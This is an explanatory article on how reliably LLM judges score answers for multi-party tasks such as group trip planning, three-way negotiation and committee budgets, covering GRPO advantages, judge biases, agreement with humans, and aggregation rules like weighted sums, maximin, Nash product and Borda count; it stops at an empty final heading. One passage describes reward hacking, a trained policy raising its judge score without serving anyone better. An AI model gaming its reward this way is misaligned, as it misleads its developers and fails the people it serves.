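# Reliability of LLM-Judge Rewards for Multi-Party Tasks

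## What a judge reward is and why multi-party tasks use one

A judge reward is a score that one language model, the LLM judge, gives to an answer written by another model, the policy, to help train it. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, each answer receives a score, and the training program makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics or code, the score can often be a verifiable reward, which comes from a rule such as checking the result against a known solution or running the code to see whether it works. Many tasks have no such rule, including multi-party tasks, where one answer must serve several people, or parties, who want different things. Examples include an itinerary for a group, a negotiated deal, and a committee's budget.

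### Three travellers and one weekend

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies group travel planning and gives a real request as an example. Three people want to take a weekend trip from Xiamen to Fuzhou, two cities in south-eastern China, for at most 500 yuan each. One is a photographer who prefers quiet spots, another has limited mobility and cannot hike, and the third is short of time and wants to see the popular sights.

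A program can check much of any plan for this trip. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 650 simulated group-planning tasks, runs nine such checks, including whether a train or flight covers every leg between cities, whether each night has a hotel, whether anyone has two activities at once, whether each sight is open at the hour of the visit, and whether every item has a cost that matches the price the planner looked up. One more line of code can add up those costs and compare the total with 500 yuan. The checks are hard to pass, and none of the nine models tested produced a fully valid plan in more than 12% of cases.

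A plan that passes all these checks may still be a poor compromise. Suppose one plan gives the photographer an hour at an empty temple at dawn and then spends two days among crowds, while another drops the most famous sight to make room for a quiet afternoon. Both plans are affordable, avoid hills and fit opening hours, but no rule determines whether the hour at dawn makes up for the crowds. Cheng and colleagues use an LLM judge for such questions. It scores whether the planner noticed conflicts and mediated them fairly, whether it considered the quieter members of the group, and whether the pace suits elderly travellers or children. They also compute group satisfaction and fairness by rule, with two points for a satisfied "must" and one for a satisfied "prefer". This is possible only because each simulated traveller comes with a hidden table of preferences, whereas a real group sends a few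 chat messages.

Negotiation has the same mixture. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had three people form a team and divide a pool of real money, with a language model as facilitator. The rules gave the participants unequal bargaining power and ruled out an even split. A program can check whether they reached a deal and whether the shares add up to the pool, but not whether a particular remark by the facilitator helped, so Liu and colleagues used an LLM judge.

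For a committee allocation task, Damle and Faltings (2025), in *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, asked language models to choose among 10 or 20 public projects for about 75 voters, on a fixed budget of 400,000 or 500,000 dollars. When the votes are numerical, a program can verify the cost and total the approvals. When voters describe their wishes in ordinary sentences, something has to turn those sentences into numbers first. Even with exact numbers, someone still has to choose how to combine them, since totalling approvals is only one way to weigh 75 people's preferences. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) gives the example of two people choosing a restaurant. One option has the highest combined satisfaction, another leaves the less satisfied diner better off, and the diners' preferences do not determine which is right.

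A judge in these tasks therefore estimates each party's utility, a number for how well the answer serves that party, and aggregates the utilities into one score. Zheng and colleagues distinguish these two steps and argue that most judges do both in a single pass, without showing how much weight each party got.

People could do the scoring instead, and for some purposes they should, but training needs a score for every answer the policy writes, which is usually too many for people to handle. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey of more than 250 papers, list much lower annotation cost as the main advantage of feedback from AI models and bias as its main drawback.

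### The training loop

Most of the work discussed here uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for training, a method *RePO* (2025) credits to Shao and colleagues (2024). One round of GRPO goes as follows.

1. The training program gives the policy a request, such as the Fuzhou weekend.
2. The policy writes several answers, with some randomness so that they differ.
3. The judge reads each answer alongside the request and returns a score.
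4. The program converts each score into an advantage, which measures how far that answer stands above or below the rest of its group.
5. The program adjusts the policy's parameters so that answers with positive advantages become more probable and answers with negative advantages less so. It then moves to the next request.

The conversion in step 4 subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

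advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Take four itineraries with invented scores of 4, 5, 6 and 9 on a ten-point scale. The mean is 6. The squared distances from it are 4, 1, 0 and 9, which average 3.5, so the standard deviation is √3.5, or about 1.87. (This is the population form, which divides by four, as in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026); that paper also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.)

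| Itinerary | Judge's score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −2 | −1.07 |
| B | 5 | −1 | −0.53 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 9 | +3 | +1.60 |

The update pushes the policy towards D, away from A and, more weakly, away from B, while C contributes nothing. The objective in *SVoT* (2026) applies the same advantage to every token (word or word fragment) of an answer. Two mechanisms keep the step small. Clipping limits how much a single update can improve the objective by changing a token's probability, and a penalty term discourages the policy from drifting far from a fixed reference model.

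If the judge is two points too harsh on all four itineraries, the advantages stay the same, because the mean also drops by two. Scores of 6.9, 7.0, 7.1 and 7.4 also produce the same advantages as the table, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small gaps. When the judge scores four plans almost equally, tenths of a point therefore determine which one the policy learns from. If all four scores are identical, the advantages are zero and the group gives the policy no learning signal, as *RePO* points out. Multi-party tasks have a further problem, because each itinerary's single score does not show which traveller lost out. If B scored 5 because it ignored the photographer, the update makes all of B less likely, including whatever it did well for the traveller who cannot hike. This last point is an inference from the formula rather than a measured result.

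### Forms of judging

Judges differ in what they return and in how much of the combining happens inside the model. Zheng and colleagues compare several forms of judge on the same travel plans, and each form ends in a score from 1 to 10.

Holistic scoring asks the judge for one overall number. In one version, the judge first assesses five aspects, including hard constraints, the timeline and fairness between travellers, and cites evidence for each before giving a score. Nobody outside the model can see how it weighed the five aspects or the three travellers to reach that score.

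With a rubric, the judge scores each criterion separately and a program adds the scores using fixed weights. Zheng and colleagues give 0.30 to constraint satisfaction, 0.25 to credible information, 0.20 to the timeline, 0.15 to fairness and 0.10 to the handling of conflicts. These weights apply to criteria rather than people, so a judge that gives one mark for constraint satisfaction across three travellers must still weigh their constraints against each other.

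A checklist breaks the task into yes-or-no questions, and a program calculates a score from the weighted share of yes answers. Zheng and colleagues include three questions on hard constraints for every traveller, so larger groups have longer checklists. They also test a method designed for several parties, in which the judge scores each traveller's satisfaction separately and a program takes the weighted average.

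In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and chooses the better one. Liu and colleagues use it to compare two possible moves by the facilitator at the same moment in a conversation, one of which may be to stay silent. GRPO requires a number for each answer, so a developer who prefers comparisons has to convert the results, for instance by calculating the share of comparisons that each answer wins.

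All of these can run on an ordinary language model with a written prompt. Developers instead fit a trained reward model to examples of human preferences or quality ratings until it predicts a score by itself. How it treats conflicts between parties depends on those examples, and examples from single-user chat may not include any such conflicts.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

People who call a judge reliable can mean at least four things, and each needs its own test.

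| Meaning | Test |
|---|---|
| Repeatable | Score the identical input several times and compare the results |
| Stable under presentation | Reword or reorder the answer without changing its content, and score it again |
| Valid | Compare the scores with what the parties actually want |
| Robust under optimization | Train a policy on the scores, then assess its answers by some other, stronger measure |

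A program that gives every plan a 7 would be perfectly repeatable and unaffected by how plans are presented, but it would measure nothing. To a lesser degree, real judges can also be repeatable without being accurate. Repeatability is easy to get, because setting a model's temperature (the randomness in its choice of words) to zero removes most of the variation between runs. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, Google's Gemini-3-Flash at temperature zero gave identical scores to identical inputs, yet its score for one Fuzhou plan could move from 3.5 to 5.5 when only the order in which the plan discussed the three travellers changed.

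On single-user tasks, a judge can score consistently and still agree poorly with human raters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges score 300 answers three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%, but their correlations with the average of nine human raters were only 0.275 and 0.340. These correlations are weak evidence about the judges developers would choose in 2026, because both judges are old and weak and the answers came from GPT-2, a very small model by current standards.

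Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, finds the same separation with stronger models and far more data (12 judges and 2,377 student essays). Correlations with human scores lay between 0.47 and 0.56. Averaging repeated calls made a judge's score steadier, but not as accurate as a second trained human rater's. The judges also differed in severity by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. These differences are less of a problem for GRPO than they seem, because a uniform offset cancels within the group, as in the worked example. The middling correlations are still a problem, because they mean that the judges put some essays in the wrong order. The study is a single-author preprint on essay grading, and it is unknown how far its numbers carry over to group plans.

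Stability under presentation has the longest list of documented failures, again mostly from tasks with one user. A judge with position bias favours an answer because of where it appears, usually first or second in a pair. One with length bias, or verbosity bias, favours longer answers, and one with self-preference favours its own output. Pan and colleagues name position bias and self-preference among the weaknesses of AI feedback, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tests eight judges for position flips and verbosity bias as part of a wider audit. Some of these biases can be managed. For example, Liu and colleagues randomize the order of the two candidates so that position doesn't systematically help either one. A judge that scores one itinerary at a time has no pair to order, but the itinerary still has to mention one traveller first, which could affect its score.

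Repeatability and stability are necessary for validity but do not guarantee it, because a score that changes erratically cannot track anything closely. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) therefore checks whether a judge is consistent across variations of the prompt before comparing it with humans.

Validity is also harder to define for several parties. If the photographer says that the plan suits her, that is evidence about her utility, but no traveller's report can show how much her satisfaction should count against the others'. Researchers usually use a panel of outsiders instead, and outsiders disagree. Liu and colleagues asked 20 annotators to choose between facilitator moves at 50 points in real conversations, with four votes on each. Individual annotators matched one another only 47% of the time. The judge matched an individual vote 66% of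 the time, and its agreement with the panel's majority reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Liu and colleagues reasonably describe the judge as a proxy for the median annotator. However, the annotators were not the people in the conversations. Liu and colleagues also appear to have revised the judge's instructions using the same 50 points, so 0.70 may be somewhat inflated.

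For training, the most important sense of reliability is robustness under optimization. Agreement with humans on a fixed sample cannot establish it, because training changes the answers. Pan and colleagues note that as a policy improves, its text moves further from the examples used to train the reward model, which then has to extrapolate. A policy may also find answers that raise the score without serving anyone better, a failure known as reward hacking.

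An earlier version of the same facilitation judge shows how a judge's errors can shape a facilitator's behaviour. With its first instructions, the judge agreed with the annotators at a kappa of only 0.29. Liu and colleagues used it to improve a playbook, a set of written rules that steers the facilitator while the underlying model stays unchanged. The playbook acquired a rule that the facilitator must speak after a set number of turns, which no annotator had endorsed. They then rewrote the instructions so that the judge first had to diagnose the state of the conversation, with quoted evidence, and score a move's timing against what that state called for. The case is unusually relevant because it involves three-party conversations, but the bad rule was written in the playbook, where anyone could read it. Under GRPO, the same habit would have gone into the policy's parameters, where it is much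 harder to find.

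## Can a judge tell how well each party is served?

Before a judge can weigh the interests of the three travellers on the Fuzhou trip, it has to estimate how well the plan suits each of them. From a few messages and the itinerary, it might score the plan 7 for the photographer. Whether that score is about right depends only on her, so studies of single-user personalization are relevant, and all the evidence in this section comes from them. The next section covers how to combine her score with the other travellers' scores.

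The studies' results range from near-perfect agreement to no better than a trivial guess. Much of this variation seems to come from what the researchers compared the judge with. Some had annotators check explicit criteria, some had outsiders read a person's profile and decide what would suit that person, and a few asked the person directly.

### Explicit criteria

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 130 phone tasks for one invented user, whose simulated phone held 3,051 records of past activity. Every request left out details. For example, a request to book the user's usual restaurant for tomorrow didn't name the restaurant or give the time or number of guests. Each task had a list of pass-or-fail criteria with the correct value of every missing detail. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, received this list along with the agent's actions and screenshots, the user's true profile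 and the hidden details of the request.

Two people then checked the judge's verdicts on 100 runs, taking 50 each. They agreed with it on 95.7% of the criteria, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. A second judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, agreed with the first judge on 95.9%. Because the two people checked different runs, there is no measure of how often two humans would agree with each other.

This is a strong result for a narrow skill. The judge only compared a booking with a restaurant, time and party size it already had, so it did not have to work out what the user wanted. Ning and colleagues also removed most of the ambiguity by editing the phone's records where the evidence for a habit was weak or mixed, until the records supported a clear preference. On the Fuzhou trip, a judge with this skill could check "cannot hike" and "at most 500 yuan", but very little of "prefers quiet spots".

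### Outsiders reading the same profile

In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026) condensed people's posts on the social network Bluesky into short biographical profiles and trained models to tailor answers to them. To check their judge, GPT-OSS-120B, they had nine computer-science graduate students make 419 comparisons. Each time, a student read a question, a profile and two answers, and chose the more personalized and useful answer. The judge agreed with the students' majority in 90.14% of cases (kappa 0.80).

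Many of these comparisons probably had an obvious winner. The answers came from two small models before and after fine-tuning, which raised the judge's average score for one of them, Qwen3-8B, from 5.59 to 7.27 out of ten. The questions came from an existing dataset and the profiles from Bluesky, so the students and the judge were agreeing about a composite person whom no one could consult.

*Puda* (Maeda, Asai and colleagues, 2026) covers travel planning, which is closer to the group case. Eight participants in Japan role-played 20 fictional people by browsing the web in character. A planning agent proposed destinations from the browsing history, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the proposals from 1 to 5 on match with the person's preferences, novelty, and the soundness of the stated reasons. Its scores had correlations of 0.53, 0.45 and 0.49, respectively, with the average scores of eight human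 raters.

The human raters also agreed only moderately with one another. Maeda and colleagues report single-rater reliabilities of 0.47, 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Comparing the judge's correlations directly with these figures is too generous to the judge, making it look at least as good as a person. The judge was compared with the average of eight people, which had a reliability of 0.80 or higher, while the single-rater figures compare one person with another. The square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together gives a rough estimate of how well a ninth person would have correlated with the average (about 0.64, 0.51 and 0.62). By that estimate, the judge did somewhat worse than one more person would have on all three criteria. Maeda and colleagues suggest that the judge applied the criteria strictly while people relied on implicit context, but they did not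 test this explanation.

Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these human comparisons in *TripScore*. They recruited 203 travel experts to compare 1,468 pairs of itineraries. Three experts judged each pair, each working on destinations they knew, and could prefer either plan or reject both. Two experts gave the same verdict 71.69% of the time, and all three agreed on 59% of the pairs.

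Qu and colleagues' own scoring system matched the experts' majority verdict 60.75% of the time. The system is only partly an LLM judge. Rules check formatting, opening hours, pacing, hotel changes and distances, while a language model assesses the choice of landmarks, the variety of sights and, for real requests, whether the plan does what the traveller asked. The researchers also fitted the system's weights to the experts' choices. They estimate that, after allowing for disagreement between experts, the system achieves about 83% of what a typical expert would. The estimate assumes that experts err at random and independently of each other.

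Pure judges did about as well or worse, depending on how one treats ties:

| Judge | Scores each plan, ties left out | Scores each plan, ties counted | Picks the better plan directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.35% | 53.05% | 58.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.42% | 49.77% | 57.94% |
| GPT-4o | 53.05% | 36.15% | 53.27% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.02% | 29.76% | 51.64% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 47.01% | 34.74% | 49.53% |

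The drop between the first two columns implies that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave both plans the same score in roughly a fifth of pairs or more, and GPT-4o in nearly a third or more. Ties matter for training because GRPO cannot teach a model to prefer one of two plans with equal scores. The judges in the last column were handicapped because they had to name a winner even where the experts rejected both plans. All five models are old by the standards of late 2026. The gap between the Gemini models and the rest suggests that the choice of judge matters a good deal.

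Li and colleagues found 90% agreement, while the best judges here barely passed 60%. One likely reason for the gap is that Qu and colleagues first discarded every plan that broke a formatting or common-sense rule, so the experts compared two workable itineraries. Training is closer to this harder case because all the answers in a GRPO group come from the same policy and may differ only slightly.

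The fitted weights raise a further doubt about using experts as the standard. Some of the requests were synthetic, with randomly assigned preferences for budget, pace and physical effort. For these, the weights that best matched the experts' verdicts were a total of 0.10 for the traveller's preferences and 1.00 for general qualities such as a sensible schedule. For real requests in the travellers' own words, the preference weight was 1.40. Either the experts mostly ignored the synthetic preferences, or the rules measured them badly. Either way, agreement with the experts on the synthetic requests reflects whether a plan is good in general much more than whether it suits a particular traveller.

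When Qu and colleagues trained a policy with GRPO, they turned off the language-model part of the reward, partly for speed and partly because they expected optimization to exploit its biases. On real requests, the share of Qwen3-8B's plans that passed the format checks rose from 77.16% after supervised fine-tuning to 88.31% after GRPO. The average score among plans that passed every format and common-sense check barely changed, from 3.46 to 3.53. Training with the remaining rule-based reward made the model produce usable plans more often, but there is little sign that those plans suited people better.

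### The users themselves

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a research assistant and asked real users to judge it. The assistant infers a profile from papers the user selects, proposes ways to tailor a report to that profile, and then writes the report. In 90-minute interviews, 21 computer-science researchers each brought five papers and three questions. Together they made 1,044 judgments of the profile statements, the proposals and how the reports carried out the proposals. They were satisfied with 73% of the items they judged.

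The researchers then tested whether four LLM judges could predict these verdicts. They matched each output a user disliked with two that the same user liked, one chosen at random and one as similar as possible in style. The judges received the same material as the user, plus a definition of the quality in question and six worked examples. Always answering "liked" would have been right two times in three, and none of the judges did significantly better than that.

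The judges may still have had some ability to tell liked outputs from disliked ones. A judge that catches half of the disliked outputs and wrongly flags a quarter of the liked ones would have an accuracy of (1/3 × 1/2) + (2/3 × 3/4) = 2/3, the same as the trivial program. It would still rank liked outputs above disliked ones more often than the reverse, and GRPO could learn something from that. Balepur and colleagues also say that a better prompt or a reward model trained on more data might work, although changing the number of worked examples made little difference.

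*Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fabbri, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from a study of 47 podcast listeners. GPT-4.1 wrote a profile of each listener from 90 days of listening history, then judged whether recommended episodes fitted the profile. The listeners gave 277 ratings of the same episodes and said which of two recommendation systems had served them better. The judge's AUC on single episodes was 0.644. AUC is the chance that a judge places a liked item above a disliked one, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 0.5. The judge chose the same system as the listener in 31 of 47 cases (66%), counting one tie. With so few listeners, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 52% to 78%. A simple text-similarity program did no better than chance on either test.

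The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The hypothetical judge above, which only ties with the trivial program, has an AUC of 0.625, so a judge nearly as good as the podcast judge could fail Balepur and colleagues' test. Both results are compatible with a judge that has a real but small ability to tell what a particular person will like.

### What a profile leaves out

A profile is a partial record of a person. Suppose the photographer's satisfaction has two independent components, one that depends on what is in her profile and one that depends on what is missing from it. Two outsiders who read the profile perfectly will agree completely, because both estimate the first component and neither can estimate the second. If each component accounts for half of the variation in her satisfaction, even a perfect reader's scores will correlate with hers at only √0.5, or about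 0.71. Outsiders can also agree because they share an assumption. If the judge and the annotators both assume that photographers like to get up for the sunrise, they will agree about a dawn visit whether or not this photographer likes to.

This would explain why judges agree most with explicit criteria, less with outsiders and least with users. But the explanation is fitted to separate studies that used different tasks, judges and measures. None of them compared one judge with all three on the same answers.

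Ning and colleagues built tasks in which some details could be recovered from records on the user's phone and others could only come from the user. Giving one agent, Qwen3.8-27B, the 50 most relevant records raised its score on the recoverable details from 35% to 63%, and adding the remaining records did not raise it further. More history barely changed its score on the details only the user could supply. When Claude Sonnet 5 was made to question the user before starting, its score on those details rose from 41.5% to 82.0%. These results are for agents doing tasks, but a judge without the same facts would face the same limit.

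The podcast study suggests the same. Giving the judge the full listening history instead of a short profile left the AUC almost unchanged (0.648 against 0.644), so summarising the history was not the main limit on the judge's performance. Listeners complained that their profiles missed favourite hosts, tone and long-standing tastes that three months of listening had not revealed.

Profiles also contain errors that checks against the source material do not catch. In a separate test with simulated users, Balepur and colleagues had a judge compare profile statements with the papers they cited, and it rated 97.1% of the best model's statements accurate. The real users still rejected many statements. Their most common complaint was wrong terms or details for their field (27.6% of the profile faults), followed by statements that applied to all of their work something true of only part of it (17.9%).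 They also rejected accurate statements that were unimportant to them, which a comparison with the papers cannot detect.

Users' own ratings have limits too. Balepur and colleagues point out that people's choices partly reflect what they believe the tool can do. For example, one participant avoided complex options until the system had shown that it "understood the basics". A traveller who rates an itinerary before leaving is also predicting how she will feel on the trip. Even so, she can draw on both components of her satisfaction to make that prediction, while an outsider can draw on only one.

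In group planning, the record often contains even less evidence of what each person wants. Hidden preference tables like GroupTravelBench's avoid this problem only if the judge can see them, in which case it is again checking explicit criteria.

### When one party is harder to read

The accuracy figures above are averages across people, so they cannot show whether a judge is accurate for some users and inaccurate for others. A model with little information about someone is likely to fall back on what most people enjoy, which works for people with common tastes but not unusual ones. Ning and colleagues' benchmark has only one user, and Fabbri and colleagues leave the extension to different user groups for future work.

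The most direct evidence concerns people with short records. The judge agreed with listeners 51% of the time when Fabbri and colleagues built profiles from five episodes, and 59% of the time when they used 20. Both figures are well below the 75% agreement on episodes in their main test, and they don't explain the gap, so the fact that agreement rose with longer records is more informative than the percentages themselves. The comparison varies only the length of the record, so it doesn't show how the judge treats unusual tastes.

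A long record can still lack relevant information. Up to 30.8% of Li and colleagues' profiles contained no music-related keywords, and only 8.31% named an artist or a track. Their recommenders got worse at music after fine-tuning on preferences that a model had inferred from these profiles. Qwen3-8B's F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and misses, fell from 0.566 to 0.358. Li and colleagues attribute the drop partly to missing information and partly to a mismatch in the data, where half of the training examples were positive but only a tenth of the test examples were.

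An invented example shows how such unevenness would affect a group. The judge gives the three Fuzhou travellers equal weight and estimates two of their scores perfectly. The third, the photographer, sent only one short message, so the judge pulls its estimates for her towards 6, a typical score. Each estimate ends up only a third as far from 6 as her true score.

| Plan | Photographer | Cannot hike | Short of time | Total |
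|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet plan, true utility | 9 | 6 | 5 | 20 |
| Quiet plan, judge's estimate | 7 | 6 | 5 | 18 |
| Popular plan, true utility | 3 | 7 | 8 | 18 |
| Popular plan, judge's estimate | 5 | 7 | 8 | 20 |

With equal weights and accurate estimates, the quiet plan scores 20 and the popular plan scores 18. The judge's estimates reverse the order. If these two plans formed a GRPO group, the popular plan would get an advantage of +1 and the quiet plan −1, whereas an accurate judge would have given them the same advantages with the signs swapped.

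This happens because each point of the photographer's true utility moves the total by a third of a point, while each point of the others' moves it by a full point. In effect, she has about 14% of the weight and the other two have 43% each. Nobody would notice this from reading the judge's instructions, which give each party a third.

Errors that scatter evenly around the truth would leave the photographer's wishes at full weight on average, but they would make the choice between plans less reliable for all three travellers. The winning plan's score would also tend to be too high, because a plan is more likely to come top if the judge overestimated her satisfaction with it. Averaging repeated scores can reduce errors that change from one call to the next, but it would not restore the weight her wishes lose when the judge pulls her scores towards 6, because that would happen on every call.

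## Choosing how much each party counts

Even a judge that estimated every party's utility perfectly would still need a rule for combining the utilities into a reward, and the best answer can depend on which reasonable rule it uses.

A hypothetical committee must choose one of three ways to divide a budget among three departments. Everyone agrees on how well each allocation serves each department, on a scale from 0 (worthless) to 1 (everything the department asked for).

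| Allocation | Department 1 | Department 2 | Department 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Z | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.45 |

### Three rules, three winners

Write u₁, u₂ and u₃ for the three departments' utilities. The weighted sum gives each department a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and scores an allocation as

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃

The economist John Harsanyi gave this rule its best-known defence in 1955. He assumed that each member of a group, and whoever decides for the group, chooses consistently between options with uncertain outcomes. He also assumed that the decider is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. He proved that the decider must then be maximizing a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The proof doesn't determine the weights, so a developer who accepts it still has to choose them.

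The maximin rule scores an allocation by its worst-served party:

min(u₁, u₂, u₃)

The maximin rule, which scores an outcome by how well the worst-off party does, is usually linked to the philosopher John Rawls. He argued that a society's institutions should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. Researchers who build group recommenders call the rule "least misery".

The Nash product multiplies the utilities:

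u₁ × u₂ × u₃

The Nash product, which multiplies the parties' utilities together, comes from John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, where each utility is a party's gain over what it would get if the talks failed. Halving any party's utility halves the product, so a loss of 0.1 lowers the product more when it falls on a party whose utility is already low.

| Allocation | Equal-weight sum | Maximin | Nash product |
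|---|---|---|---|
| X | **0.667** | 0.20 | 0.162 |
| Y | 0.600 | **0.60** | 0.216 |
| Z | 0.650 | 0.45 | **0.252** |

If these three allocations formed a GRPO group, X would have an advantage of +0.98 with the sum as the reward, −1.31 with maximin and −1.30 with the Nash product. With the same perfect estimates, training would therefore push the policy towards X or away from it depending on how the reward combines them.

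The weights matter as much as the rule. If department 3's weight rises from 1/3 to 0.40 and the other two get 0.30 each, X scores 0.27 + 0.27 + 0.08 = 0.62 and Z scores 0.24 + 0.21 + 0.18 = 0.63, so Z now wins. The two tie when department 3's weight is 0.375, only about four percentage points above an equal share. Under holistic scoring, nobody would see a shift of this size. The next section reports how far judges' weights move.

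The rules don't always conflict. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes a model that reads a group's written opinions and drafts a statement the group could endorse. Choosing among its drafts with an explicit utilitarian formula raised both the average rating and the lowest rating, compared with baselines that included the same system without this step. Some drafts were presumably better for nearly everyone, and any sensible rule would rank those higher. One can infer that the choice of rule probably matters more later in training, once the policy has stopped writing plainly bad answers and most remaining differences between answers help one party at another's expense.

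### Comparing one party's points with another's

A sum treats 0.1 for department 1 as worth the same as 0.1 for department 3. Economists call this an interpersonal comparison of utility, and it is hard to justify by observation. For example, one traveller may give a hotel a 9, while another who likes it just as much never rates anything above 7.

Suppose department 3 had used a more generous scale, raising all its scores by 50%, to 0.3 for X, 0.9 for Y and 0.675 for Z. Its ranking of the allocations and the ratios between its scores stay the same. But the sums are now 2.1, 2.1 and 2.175, so Z wins instead of X. Z also wins under maximin, because its lowest score is now 0.675 and Y's is still 0.6. The Nash products all grow by 50%, so Z stays ahead under that rule, and the GRPO advantages don't change because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the increase.

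The Nash product has a different weakness. It depends on where each party's zero lies. If department 3 would get 0.2 without an agreement, its gains are 0 from X, 0.4 from Y and 0.25 from Z. The product is then 0.144 for Y and 0.140 for Z, so Y wins. Subtracting 0.2 from all of department 3's scores would not change the order of the weighted sums.

A rule that uses only rankings avoids both problems. *Lark* (2025), a system in which language-model agents propose strategies for several stakeholders, uses a weighted Borda count. Each stakeholder ranks the k candidates, and a candidate in place r earns k − r points. A program then multiplies the points by the stakeholder's declared weight and adds them up. With equal weights, X gets 4 points from the three departments, Z gets 3 and Y gets 2.

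| Change to all of one party's scores | Weighted sum | Maximin | Nash product | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a positive number | Winner can change | Winner can change | Same winner | Same winner |
| Add or subtract a number | Same winner | Winner can change | Winner can change | Same winner |

Rankings leave out how strongly each party prefers one option to another. Department 3 ranks X last, but that doesn't show that X would give it almost nothing.

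Another common remedy is to rescale each party's scores so that its worst option counts as 0 and its best as 1. This puts everyone on the same scale, but it treats the gap between best and worst as equally important to each party. A traveller who barely minds where the group goes then has as much influence as one who cares a lot. Under GRPO, rescaling would also make a plan's score depend on which other plans the policy wrote for the same request.

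When a developer asks an LLM judge to rate each traveller's satisfaction from 1 to 10, the judge makes the interpersonal comparison. The developer is then assuming that a 7 for the photographer represents the same level of satisfaction as a 7 for the traveller who cannot hike. The single-user studies in the previous section do not test this assumption.

### What Arrow's and Gibbard–Satterthwaite's theorems imply

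*Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, presents two theorems as the reason no voting rule is perfect when there are three or more options.

Arrow's theorem is about turning individual rankings into a group ranking. It assumes that members may rank the options in any order and asks for a consistent group ranking that meets the following conditions:

- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
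- The group's order of A and B depends only on how the members order those two.
- No one member's preferences always prevail.

No rule meets all of them, and the Borda count breaks the second. If the committee's list gains two allocations that nobody would adopt, the winner can change. When departments 1 and 2 rank both additions at the bottom and department 3 ranks them just above X, X gets 8 points and Z gets 9. In a GRPO group, the extra allocations would be other answers that the policy happened to sample.

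The theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, so it does not rule out a multi-party reward that is a weighted sum of comparable utilities. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that numerical utilities are not enough if they can't be compared across people. A developer who uses a weighted sum therefore gets a consistent ordering by assuming how one person's points compare with another's, and needs to defend that assumption.

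The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers any rule that picks one winner from the members' reported rankings, without using chance, and under which at least three options can win. Unless the rule always follows one member, someone can sometimes do better by misreporting their ranking. *Lark* describes its Borda count as robust to strategic manipulation, which cannot be right in general. For example, if departments 1 and 2 each have a weight of 0.32 and department 3 has a weight of 0.36, honest rankings give X the win with 1.28 points to Z's 1.00. If department 3 falsely ranks Z first and Y second, Z wins with 1.36 points, and department 3's utility rises from 0.2 to 0.45.

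The theorem doesn't establish how often such chances arise or how easily people find them. Department 3, for example, needed a fair idea of how the others would vote. The theorem also has an important exception for questions with a single dimension, where each party has an ideal point and likes options less the further they are from it. Suppose three departments want to spend 20,000, 30,000 and 70,000 dollars on a shared laboratory. The average is 40,000, and the third department could raise it to its own ideal of 70,000 by asking for 160,000. The median would stay at 30,000. An analysis from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reaches the same conclusions about averaging and the one-dimensional median. According to it, groups can distort an average without colluding, because each member gains by exaggerating alone. Most multi-party tasks have many dimensions, so the median is useful mainly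 for parts of them, such as a group's spending limit.

### Overstating needs to a judge

Numerical utilities give parties more room to exaggerate than rankings do, and a different exaggeration works under each rule. Under the equal-weight sum, department 3 can claim that Y is worth 1.0 to it, which raises Y's total to 2.2, above X's 2.0. Under maximin, department 1 can pretend that Y is worth only 0.3 to it, so that Z wins and department 1 gets 0.8 instead of 0.6. Under the Nash product, department 3 can understate Z's value as 0.3, so that Y wins.

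Parties describe their preferences to an LLM judge in messages rather than numbers, and the judge turns "I'd rather not walk far" or "long walks ruin my day" into a utility. If the judge also decides the weights, a forceful message can help its writer in two ways, by changing the estimate of what the writer wants and by making the writer count for more. Fixed weights prevent only the second. Honest parties can also gain or lose from how forcefully they write. The 2022 work on consensus statements notes a risk that people treat quality as a sign of agreement, which would give confident or authoritative members more influence over the outcome. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) lists dominance by more articulate agents among the known failures of group decisions made by language models.

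Exaggeration is probably a bigger problem after training than during it. The people in a training request usually gain nothing from the policy's answer, so they have little reason to exaggerate. But a judge that favours emphatic parties would teach the policy to favour them too, and users could later discover that exaggerating gets them better treatment. No study covered here tests whether this happens.

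### Rules that models follow when nobody names one

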